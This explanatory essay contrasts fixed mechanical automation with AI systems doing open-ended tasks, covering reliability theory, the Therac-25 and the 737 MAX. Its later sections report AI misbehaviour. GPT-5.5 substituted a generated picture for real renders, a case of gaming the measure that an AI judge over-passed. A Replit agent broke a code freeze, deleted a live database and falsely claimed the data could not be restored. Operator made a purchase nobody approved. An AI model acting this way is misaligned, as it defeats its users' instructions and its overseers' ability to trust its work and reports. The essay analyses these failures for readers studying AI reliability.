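# How Automating Open-Ended Tasks Differs from Earlier Mechanical Automation: Errors, Stakes and Prediction

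## What separates a fixed task from an open-ended one

Automation means having a machine or program do work that a person would otherwise do. For most of two centuries, automation was fixed, meaning that the machine or program carried out a procedure its designers had written down in full. Looms, elevators, payroll software and factory robots all worked this way. Many AI systems of the 2020s do open-ended tasks instead. For example, a manager can ask one to find out why the company's website has become slow, and nobody could have written down the steps to the answer beforehand.

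To predict how AI systems that do open-ended tasks will go wrong, or how fast they will spread, people often look at how older machines broke down, what the breakdowns cost, and how long factories and offices took to adopt the machines. Whether that history is a good guide depends on how deeply fixed and open-ended tasks differ. Economists were trying to distinguish the two well before today's AI systems existed.

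### Rules that people can state, and rules they cannot

Most later work starts from the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks that Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) drew in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. To work out which parts of a job a computer can take over, they began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, arguably the first digital computer, which wove patterned cloth from a program of punched cards. By 2003 such machines were enormously faster and cheaper, but like the loom, they still executed stored instructions that specified unambiguously what to do in every contingency.

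A task is routine if a machine can do it by following programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them as code. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine. Driving through city traffic was nonroutine in 2003, and so was reading the handwriting on a personal cheque. Plenty of dull work, such as cleaning an office, is nonroutine because it has never had rules that a machine could follow.

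The economists then split both groups into manual work and work with information. They expected computers to replace a great deal of labour in record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly, to make workers more productive in medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and management, and to have little effect either way on janitors and truck drivers. American data for 1960 to 1998 supported their main predictions. From the 1970s on, labour moved out of routine tasks and into analysis and dealing with people, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest.

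People cannot state the rules for some of the things they do every day. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a thorough course in the theory of the motor car does not teach anyone to drive. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, named this observation Polanyi's paradox and gave everyday examples such as breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph. The paradox is a hard limit on conventional programming, because the programmer has to tell the computer exactly what to do.

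### Two ways round the paradox

Engineers have still automated some of these tasks, and Autor sorted their methods into two kinds. One is environmental control, which means simplifying the machine's surroundings until a fixed procedure is enough.

Autor's first example is windshields. In car plants, robots fit windshields to new cars as they move down the line, but companies that replace broken windshields send technicians. The robots' task is easier because each car body arrives in a known position with a clean frame, and the right pane is ready. A technician has to remove a broken pane, prepare a used frame and fit the new glass to whatever is left. Autor judged that this took far more adaptation on the spot than any robot of the time could manage.

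Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that control of the environment is a substitute for flexibility, as Autor and colleagues noted in 2003. This substitution is so common that people stop noticing it. A car needs smooth, hard ground, which hardly exists in nature, so Americans have covered an area about the size of Ohio with roads, parking lots and similar surfaces.

The Kiva warehouse, which Autor described in more detail, shows how much of a job a clever layout can make routine. In an ordinary online retailer's warehouse, people run and climb among the shelves to find each item. Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, instead put the goods on uniform free-standing racks, which low motorised carts lift from below and carry across the floor. When a delivery comes in, the dispatch software sends empty racks to the loading area, where workers place the goods at exact positions.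 When a customer orders, the software sends the right racks to a packing station, where a laser pointer marks the item and a worker picks it up and boxes it. Only people touch the merchandise. The layout splits one difficult job into a large routine part, moving racks over a level surface, and a smaller part that still needs human hands and eyes.

The example also shows a weakness in the routine/nonroutine labels. The 2003 paper listed "picking or sorting" among routine manual tasks. Eleven years later, Autor wrote that no workable or affordable robot could replace a warehouse picker. Both statements can be true, since picking identical parts from a tray is very different from picking a toaster from a crowded shelf. Whether a task is routine depends on its setting, and someone has usually paid to create the setting that makes it routine.

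The other method is machine learning, in which the machine infers the procedure from examples. Suppose an engineer wants a program that recognises chairs in pictures. A rule that requires legs, a seat and a back excludes many chairs that have no back and some that have no legs, but a looser rule includes tables. A child can recognise chairs more reliably than these rules but can't explain how. With machine learning, the engineer instead collects a large set of labelled pictures. During training, an algorithm uses them to estimate which attributes make the label "chair" more or less likely. The resulting statistical model then labels new pictures.

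In 2014, Autor found the tools uncannily accurate at times, usually so-so and occasionally unfathomable. He reported that computer scientists disagreed about where this would lead. Some expected more data and computing power to bring machines up to human level or past it, while others suspected that machines would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the worry about exceptions remains.

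### Language models and agents

Language models are a product of machine learning. A language model is a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next after a given text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Its developers train it instead of writing its rules themselves. They first train it on an enormous body of text, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and then on worked examples and scored attempts so that it follows instructions.

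An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Most agents run a language model in a loop. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and outputs a command. An ordinary program executes the command and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the work is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or money.

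In late 2026, people use language models at work to draft, summarise, translate and answer questions, and they give longer jobs to agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists changing code, managing databases and running complicated workflows among the tasks agents now do on their own. Some of this work is clearly on the nonroutine side of the 2003 table, which gave legal writing as an example of work that computers would help with but not take over.

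Such cases had been accumulating for years. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, pointed out that a basic driverless car appeared two years after economists had used city driving as an example of what computers could not do, and that software had since learned to read handwriting. One defence of the old distinction is that learning algorithms uncover the unspoken rules people follow, so these tasks were more routine than anyone had realised. Susskind thinks this is only part of the explanation, because a machine may follow rules unlike any human's. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating some 200 million moves a second, and its designers did not need to find out how Kasparov thought.

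On this view, whether people can explain how they do a task is a poor test of whether a machine can do it. Susskind proposes asking whether the task is "routinisable", meaning that someone can write a routine that lets a machine perform it, whether or not the routine resembles how a person does it. This correction seems right, but it is of limited use for predicting what machines will be able to do, because the set of routinisable tasks keeps growing and the surest sign that a task belongs to it is that a machine already does it. A description of the task itself would be more helpful.

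### Four features of an open-ended task

A task is open-ended when nobody can completely specify its inputs, goal, steps or standard of success in advance. Each of these features can be specified to a greater or lesser degree.

1. Inputs that nobody can list. A payroll program takes in hours, pay rates and tax codes. A car in a city may meet a mattress in the road, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.
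2. A goal that nobody can write down in full. "Stop at the fourth floor" is complete. "Make this report clearer" leaves out most of what the person wants, including things they would notice only on seeing them go wrong.
3. A wide choice of actions. An elevator can go up, go down, stop, and open or close its doors. Someone with a keyboard and access to a company's servers can do nearly anything the servers allow.
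4. A result that is hard to check. A gauge settles in seconds whether a steel pin has the right diameter. An expert may need days to establish whether a legal brief is sound.

The table gives ratings for six machines, each in its normal setting. The ratings are rough judgements, and specialists such as elevator designers might disagree with one or two.

| Machine | Inputs hard to list | Goal hard to write down | Width of choice | Result hard to check |
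|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power loom | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Automatic elevator | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Computer-controlled machine tool | Low | Low | Low while running | Low |
| Aircraft autopilot | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Driverless car | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Software-writing agent | High | High | High | Medium to high |

A power loom works on yarn of a known kind, repeats one cycle of movements and produces cloth whose flaws a weaver can see. An elevator responds to a few buttons and sensors. In a tall building its goal is slightly vague, because someone has to decide how to weigh one passenger's long wait against several short ones, but engineers can write that decision into a formula once.

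A programmer chooses the path of a machine tool's cutter beforehand, and an operator clamps a known block of metal in a known place, so no choices remain once cutting starts. The tool can cut an immense variety of shapes, which can make it look more flexible than it is.

Engineers who design an autopilot cannot control the aircraft's surroundings or list every gust it will meet. But they can describe the flight by a few measurable quantities, such as speed, height and the angle of the wings, and set limits on each. These limits are part of the autopilot's operating envelope, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. The pilot has to fly the aircraft outside this envelope, but inside it the autopilot needs only a formula that turns a deviation from the set course into a movement of the control surfaces.

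No short list of quantities describes a street. A driverless car has only a few controls, but it can combine them in many ways over a journey, and the goal of driving safely without holding everyone up involves a trade-off nobody has fully spelled out. A journey that went well by luck is harder to spot than a crash. Engineers can make the task less open-ended by mapping the roads first, which is why Autor compared Google's 2014 test car to a train on invisible tracks.

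The software-writing agent is at the open-ended extreme. It receives requests in ordinary language about programs that its developers have never seen. It can change any file it has access to and run any command it has permission for. Tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for.

A manager can make an open-ended task much more like a fixed one by giving narrower instructions. "Rename this function everywhere and make sure the existing tests still pass" is close to a fixed task, whether a person or a machine does it. For the same reason, it makes little sense to call a whole occupation open-ended. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, had online raters score 2,069 work activities from 964 American occupations on 23 statements about their suitability for machine learning. Most occupations included some suitable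 tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them. The scores reflect the techniques of 2018 and would be different today, but the finding that jobs mix suitable and unsuitable tasks does not depend on the exact numbers.

### Chess, and why the features come apart

The four features mostly rise together in the table, but they do not have to. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) picked chess as a first target for machines that do more than arithmetic, partly because its allowed moves and its goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. Two of the features are as low as they can be, because the goal fits in a sentence and anyone who knows the rules can check who won. The inputs are only positions on a board of 64 squares.

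But chess has too many possible sequences of moves for a machine to check them all. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities. A typical game lasts forty such pairs of moves, which gives about 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position is equally impractical, because there are about 10⁴³ positions.

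Simpler games don't have this problem. In Nim, where the players take matches from piles, a short binary calculation shows who is winning, and engineers had already built a machine that plays it perfectly. In 1914, Torres y Quevedo had built a device that used explicit rules to play the chess ending of king and rook against king. No such rule is known for full chess, so Shannon proposed using a score as a stand-in for the goal. The program looks a few moves ahead and scores each position it reaches. It counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, makes small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement, and subtracts the opponent's total. It assumes the opponent will always make the most damaging reply, and picks the move that leaves it best off after that reply.

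The score is crude, and Shannon thought that any principle of chess play probably has counterexamples. A programmer can still use a crude score because it can be tested against the true goal, which is winning games. If a change to the formula makes the program lose more games, the change was bad. Deep Blue combined the same basic idea with far more computing power.

Reading the amount on a handwritten cheque is nearly the opposite case. Nobody can list all the ways people write a seven, but the goal is exact, the possible answers are few, and another person can check the answer at a glance. Machine learning dealt with the unlistable inputs, much as search and fast hardware dealt with the wide choice of moves in chess. We can't judge how open a machine's task is from how engineers built it, since a largely hand-written program can face an immense choice of actions and a learned one can do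 something quite narrow.

That leaves vague goals and results that are hard to check, which cause trouble for both methods. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that hand-written software easily automates what people can specify, while learned software easily automates what they can verify. The developers of a learned system need to be able to restart the task, run many attempts and score each one automatically. Where they can, as in mathematics and much of programming, training can make a system highly capable, possibly better than the best experts. Progress is slower in creative and strategic work and in tasks that depend on context and common sense. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had used a related criterion in 2018, that people can measure a task's actions and outputs well enough for a machine to learn how the two connect.

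Karpathy argues from how training works and offers no measurements. His argument does fit the awkward case of software-writing agents. Much of their work is open-ended in every respect, but programs come with tests, and developers can train against a test even if it captures only a fraction of what the user wanted.

### Terms for comparing failures

How open a task is does not determine how a machine fails at it or how much the failure matters. An error mode is a characteristic way a system fails, as distinct from how often it fails. Suppose two agents each fail at ten tasks out of a hundred. One fails at the same ten every time, all involving dates, while the other fails at a different ten on each run. Rabanser and colleagues object to plain success rates because these rates hide this difference. The first agent's owner can avoid giving it tasks that involve dates, but the second agent's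 owner has to check everything.

Stakes are the size, spread and reversibility of the harm a failure can cause. They depend as much on where people use a system as on what the system is. For example, a fault in an elevator can kill someone even though the elevator's task is fixed, while a language model that suggests cat names has an open-ended task but can do no worse than suggest a bad name.

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues draw their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide it into four parts: whether a system behaves the same way when someone repeats a task, whether it still performs well when conditions change, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how severe its failures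 are. They treat all four as separate from capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable. An elevator can do very little, but it can be extremely reliable within the conditions it was designed for.

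## How machines with a fixed procedure fail

An elevator can fail because a part breaks or because its designers wrote the wrong procedure. Engineers have studied broken parts for far longer, and most of their methods for predicting failure came from that work.

### Failure rates and the bathtub curve

Reliability theory grew out of the work of nineteenth-century insurers, who needed to know how many ships would be lost and how many policyholders would die each year. Its basic quantity is the failure rate, the share of still-working units that fail in the next unit of time. If 1,000 pumps of one design are running at the start of a 720-hour month and two fail during it, the failure rate for that month is about 2.8 failures per million hours of running.

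The failure rate of most products follows a bathtub-shaped curve as they age, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from NIST, the American standards institute. Failures are frequent in the first weeks or months because of manufacturing mistakes that were not caught in the final test. The rate then falls and stays low and level, with failures happening at random. Most units spend most of their lives in this period. The rate eventually rises again as materials wear out.

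On the level stretch, the mean time to failure is one divided by the failure rate. For equipment that is repaired and reused, engineers call this the mean time between failures. A rate of one failure per 100,000 hours gives a mean of 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. This figure is easy to mistake for a lifetime. Even if the rate never rose, about 63% of units would fail before reaching the mean. The rate may well rise, since a part with a mean of 100,000 hours on the level stretch can still wear out after 20,000.

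The bathtub curve is also less common than its fame suggests. The United Airlines engineers Stan Nowlan and Howard Heap sorted aircraft equipment by how its chance of failure changed with age, and found six patterns. Only 4% of the items followed the full bathtub curve, and 89% had no wear-out stage. *Failure probability curves*, an article from the lubrication engineers' society STLE, reports very similar percentages in Swedish aircraft data from 1973. Simple parts such as tyres and brake pads wear out with age, but complex equipment mostly doesn't, and overhauling it on a schedule can cause a new round of early failures.

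### Listing failures in advance

A broken part in a machine with a fixed procedure is usually easy to notice because everyone knows what the machine should do. An elevator that stops between floors, for example, is out of order. Faults also tend to recur under the same conditions, so a mechanic can reproduce them, and a cracked shaft or burnt contact often shows where they began. The American aviation regulator requires this kind of consistency in flight-critical software, according to Rabanser and colleagues. The software must run deterministically, which means that the same inputs always produce the same result.

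Failure mode and effects analysis depends on this regularity. Engineers list a machine's parts, the ways each part can fail, and what each failure would do to the whole machine. For example, the switch that senses whether an elevator's doors are shut can stick in either position. If it sticks in the "open" position, the elevator won't move, and passengers are inconvenienced until a mechanic fixes it. If it sticks in the "shut" position, the elevator can set off with its doors open, and nobody will know about the fault until that happens. The engineers might then choose a switch that tends to fail in the "open" position, or add a second switch. They can also draw a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

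The switch stuck on "shut" failed silently, giving no sign that anything was wrong. Aviation engineers call this a latent failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises aircraft makers to eliminate dangerous latent failures where practical, and otherwise to limit how long they can last. One way to comply is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below one in a thousand. A part that fails silently once in 100,000 hours would then need checking at least every 100 hours.

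Even a complicated machine may have only a few ways to fail if it has few possible outputs. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind ahead. Its software may be intricate, but the system can fail only by giving a false alert, giving misleading information or failing to predict windshear.

The method has gaps. Nobody can analyse every element of a modern microchip, so engineers analyse its functions instead and compensate with pessimistic assumptions. They also tend to list only the main ways a part can fail, so they can miss an obscure one, such as an intermittent short circuit that disables the monitor meant to detect it.

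### Redundancy and shared causes

When one part is not reliable enough, engineers can install two. Suppose a chemical plant has two emergency shutdown channels, either of which can stop the process alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). A third such channel would reduce that to once in a billion.

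In a similar example from NIST, a space probe's computer has a mean time to failure of 30 months, which gives it a 45% chance of lasting through a two-year mission. With an identical spare that switches on when the first computer fails, the chance rises to 81%.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that 5% of each shutdown channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the room they share. Floods alone will then disable the pair on one demand in 20,000, about fifty times the failure rate calculated by assuming independence. A third channel in the same room would hardly help, because the same flood would disable it too.

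Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several units fail together from one shared cause. The FAA's examples of shared causes include fires, leaking fluids, a lost power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance. A design mistake can cancel the entire benefit of a second channel. Two channels that run the same program on the same input will make the same error, so if a bad instruction causes the one failure in 1,000, the pair also fails once in 1,000.

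### What the numerical targets assume

Safety engineers use this arithmetic to meet numerical targets. The FAA ranks failures by the harm they could do and requires the more harmful ones to be less likely.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
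| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The last row is the source of aviation's well-known target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, though, and the FAA says its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

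British regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic hazard from their work on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore allowed all such faults together to cause one accident per ten million hours. Because adding up every hazard was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share, or one accident per billion hours.

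The number looks more precise than this basis supports. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, and because a separate rule prohibits designs in which any single failure, however improbable, could cause a catastrophe.

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems across many industries and has four safety integrity levels. For a function that a plant needs only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 allows fewer than one failure in 10 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows fewer than one in 10,000. (Rabanser and colleagues quote a limit of one in 100,000 for level 4, which is the bottom of that level's band.) For functions that run continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 allows fewer than one in 100 million hours.

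Nobody can confirm the strictest of these figures by testing the finished machine. The more reliable a product is, the fewer failures it produces for demonstrating that reliability, which NIST calls the paradox of reliability analysis. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without one, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

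Engineers therefore calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. They assume that they know those rates, that they have found any shared causes of failure, and that the aircraft mostly stays inside its operating envelope. The calculation largely leaves out mistakes. The FAA treats an error by a designer or a pilot as a possible cause of a failure, not as a failure itself, and does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. For complex software, which has too many possible states to test them all, it accepts evidence that the developers worked systematically to find and correct their mistakes. Engineers can therefore infer little from a target of one in a billion about the chance that somebody specified the wrong behaviour.

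### The Therac-25

Such mistakes can do serious harm. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died, as the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices*. No official body ever investigated the accidents, so how the manufacturer developed the software is only partly known.

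The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had two modes. One treated patients directly with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. The other fired a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. The strong beam could kill a patient if the target was not in place. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, physical devices that blocked the beam when the parts were in the wrong position. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

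Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died because of a race condition, an error that appears only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator corrected the mode on the screen during those seconds, one part of the program missed the correction, and the machine could fire the strong beam without the target. Only an operator practised enough to type quickly could trigger the fault. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce it after the first Tyler accident.

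*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) points out that the older Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed people on the Therac-25. The Therac-20's interlocks made the error little more than a nuisance, so years of safe treatment with that machine were weak evidence that the software was safe.

Repairs did not stop the overdoses. The machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, was modified in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. That December, a woman treated at Yakima developed red stripes on her hip. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until people understood the later accidents. In January 1987 the Yakima machine overdosed a second patient because of a different error. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped a safety check whenever the counter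 was zero.

These failures differed from a cracked shaft because nothing had worn out. The machine seemed to work between accidents, and the people who examined it often found nothing wrong. The software still followed a fixed procedure, and the error could recur whenever somebody recreated the conditions that triggered it, but those conditions were hard to find.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Therac-25 software, which contained coding errors, the software in the Boeing 737 MAX carried out its procedure as designed. A new function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 off Indonesia and in March 2019 in Ethiopia, the sensor gave a false reading of a dangerously steep angle. MCAS pushed the nose down, then did so again after the pilots corrected it. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

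The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Comparing the two would have shown that they disagreed, and Boeing added this check before the aircraft returned to service.

The rule against catastrophic single failures did not prevent this, because it applies only to failures that engineers have classed as catastrophic. A single fault may cause a major failure if it is rare enough. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond quickly. But the false reading also set off other cockpit warnings, which made the situation more confusing than the analysis had allowed for.

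The FAA still lets aircraft makers assume in their safety assessments that the crew will respond correctly to a warning, provided the warning is recognisable, the workload is not excessive, and specialists have first reviewed whether the assumption is realistic. Its 2024 guidance also implements a requirement, passed by Congress after the crashes, that makers clearly document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

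### Leveson's case against blaming broken parts

Leveson and Turner argue that most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements, the statements of what the software is supposed to do. The requirements omit something or mishandle some state of the machine or its surroundings, and the program then does what its designers asked for. On this account, the Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors played a part, and the 737 MAX, whose crashes came more than thirty years later, is much closer to the typical case.

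They conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which the software runs. A program with a long record of safe use can be dangerous in a new machine, as the error carried over from the Therac-20 shows. Fixing bugs one at a time isn't enough, since complex software will always have another. Designers have to assume that the software will sometimes misbehave and arrange the rest of the machine so that nobody gets hurt when it does. Hardware interlocks do this well, but only while they are independent of the software. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so the same software error can cause both the original failure and the failure of the backup.

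Leveson and Turner draw on long experience but give no count of accidents to support the word "most". It can also be hard to tell a coding error from a flawed requirement. If nobody wrote down that the machine must handle a correction typed within eight seconds, the Tyler fault looks as much like an omission in the requirements as a mistake in the code.

The objection that a faulty part was to blame for the 737 MAX crashes seems weaker, even though they began with a bad sensor reading. Engineers know that sensors fail regularly, which is why the aircraft had two. The specification let just one of them move the tail repeatedly, so even a perfectly built aircraft would have had the same weakness.

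### Error modes older than AI

Before language models, machines with fixed procedures had failed silently, failed together from a shared cause, and failed only under conditions that investigators struggled to recreate. They had also followed instructions exactly when those instructions were wrong for the situation, and acted in ways that surprised their operators. An AI system that does any of these things is repeating an old kind of error, though it may do so more often or in more places.

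Investigators of the older failures had a written procedure to examine. Once they understood the Tyler accidents, they could identify the part of the program that missed the operator's correction, reproduce the error, and tell every hospital with a Therac-25 what to avoid. With MCAS, engineers could read the rule that relied on a single sensor and replace it on every aircraft.

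## How systems that do open-ended tasks fail

Nobody can read a language model the way engineers can read the MCAS rule, and an investigator can rarely trace a wrong answer to a few of the model's billions of numbers. People who study these failures therefore describe them mostly by what the system did and when. Five error modes recur, and each resembles errors made by older machines and human workers.

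### Wrong answers with no warning

In October 2023, New York City announced a chatbot, running on Microsoft's AI software, that would answer business owners' questions about city rules. Five months later, reporters who tried it got answers that could have led owners to break the law. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) described answers stating that employers could take their workers' tips and that landlords could turn tenants away because of their source of income. The chatbot answered no when the reporters asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance. Quartz noted that the city's own website lists such refusals as illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. The chatbot also answered that shops could refuse cash, which the city had banned in 2020.

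A language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones. It calculates which text is likely, and nothing in that calculation checks the result against the law. The answer about rental assistance would have been correct in many other parts of the United States, which may be why the model produced it. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the model official documents. The New York chatbot was supposed to draw on the city's websites, but a model can still misread or ignore such sources.

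Training can also encourage guessing. Suppose developers give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

The chatbot's wrong answers were as fluent as its right ones. The nearest equivalent in a fixed machine is the elevator door switch that sticks in the "shut" position, because it also sends a normal signal when something is wrong. Engineers can put that switch on a list of parts to inspect every month, but nobody can list all the questions that business owners might ask. The closest human equivalent is a clerk who bluffs, but many clerks hesitate or ask someone when they are unsure, and the customer notices.

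The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information* quoted a spokesperson who said the site called the tool a pilot and told users to double-check its answers. A business owner who has to look up every answer gains little from asking the chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would end the "unusable" chatbot to help close a budget gap.

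### Meeting the measure and missing its purpose

Developers often train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. The formula is always simpler than what the developers want. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare it to an employment contract. Human contracts are usually incomplete, perhaps necessarily so, meaning that they don't specify what to do in every situation. They still work fairly well because laws, customs and shared expectations fill the gaps. A painter whose contract says only "paint the hall white" won't paint over the windows. A reward function has no such support unless somebody builds it, and the researchers propose that AI systems learn to fill gaps in their instructions as people do.

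An incomplete measure can work well for years and then fail when a person or system pursues it hard enough. Suppose a writer has ten hours to divide between making a report thorough and making it accurate, and the report's value to the client is the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. An even split gives a value of 25 (5 × 5). The client can measure only thoroughness, by counting pages, and pays for that alone. If the writer moves one hour from accuracy to thoroughness, the value falls slightly, to 24 (6 × 4). If the writer spends all ten hours on thoroughness to maximize the payment, the value falls to zero (10 × 0).

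The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 2026 case in which an architecture job called for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture computed from a 3D model, so it shows a client what the design would look like once built. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model without surface textures and, instead of renders, a picture made with an image generator. The picture was photorealistic, as the brief required, but it did not show the design. One example is not enough to tell whether training had rewarded this kind of substitution.

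An automated checker could come to reward a false render, an image that doesn't match the 3D file it is supposed to show. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, itself an AI agent, and calibrated it on older models so that its pass rate matched that of human judges. On GPT-5.5, the automated judge passed 17.9% of projects, while people passed 6.25%. To catch a false render, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and current agents are weak at operating that kind of software. A developer who trained a model to satisfy such a judge would be rewarding convincing images even when the 3D file was wrong.

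A thermostat mounted above a radiator also satisfies its measure without serving its purpose, since it turns off the heating while the rest of the room is cold. It has only one way of doing this, and the occupant soon notices. An agent can choose from many actions, some of which satisfy the measure in ways its developers never considered. Human workers resemble agents more closely than a thermostat does. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened huge numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. They knew what the targets were for, so a system that understood the purpose of its instructions could still fail in this way.

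### Shortcuts that are missing in real use

Machine learning systems learn whatever patterns in their training examples help predict the answer. Some of these patterns exist only because of how people collected the examples. A system that relies on one will do well in tests on data collected the same way but badly in practice.

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, sold a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients with sepsis do better if doctors treat it early. The model calculated each patient's risk from the hospital's records, including whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. In past records such an order is an excellent clue, because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection. But hospitals wanted the model to warn doctors who did not yet suspect an infection, and their patients' records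 would not contain that clue.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the predictor on about 38,000 hospital stays. When they compared a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not, the predictor gave the first patient the higher score 63% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%. At the alert level they studied, the predictor missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. The gap between the Michigan and Epic results could have several causes, including differences between hospitals and in the definition of sepsis. A second Michigan team later tested the shortcut more directly, using only data from before doctors had begun tests or treatment, and found the predictor no better than a coin toss. By then Epic had revised the predictor to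 rely less on antibiotic orders.

The predictor only outputs a number, so it is much narrower than an agent, but the same mechanism can affect any system that learns from examples. For instance, an agent trained on software projects with thorough tests may rely on those tests to find its mistakes and do badly on a project without them.

The Therac-25 case was similar in one respect, since good results had again depended on something missing from the new setting. Its software error became lethal without the interlocks of the earlier machine. An engineer could have discovered this dependence by comparing the two designs. A learned shortcut is harder to find because nobody decided to include it and the model may combine hundreds of inputs. Epic's was comparatively easy to spot because antibiotic orders were on the list of inputs. The nearest human equivalents are a student who has memorised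 past exam papers and a junior doctor who "diagnoses" sepsis after seeing what the senior doctor prescribed.

### Acting beyond instructions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI programming tools. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission, but the agent ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also produced a message that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases that agents use during development from live ones.

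The harm was smaller in a case from that February. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip. Fowler had not approved the purchase, even though OpenAI had designed the agent to ask for confirmation before buying anything. The company acknowledged that its safeguard had failed.

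An instruction to an agent is only more text in the record of its run, which helps explain both failures. It makes forbidden commands less likely but doesn't block them. A long record full of error messages and half-finished work can outweigh an instruction given much earlier, and developers who score agents mainly on finishing tasks may strengthen that tendency. A permission can block a command. If the agent's account has no right to delete the database, nothing the model outputs will delete it. The Replit agent later wrote that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generates explanations the same way it generates all its other text.

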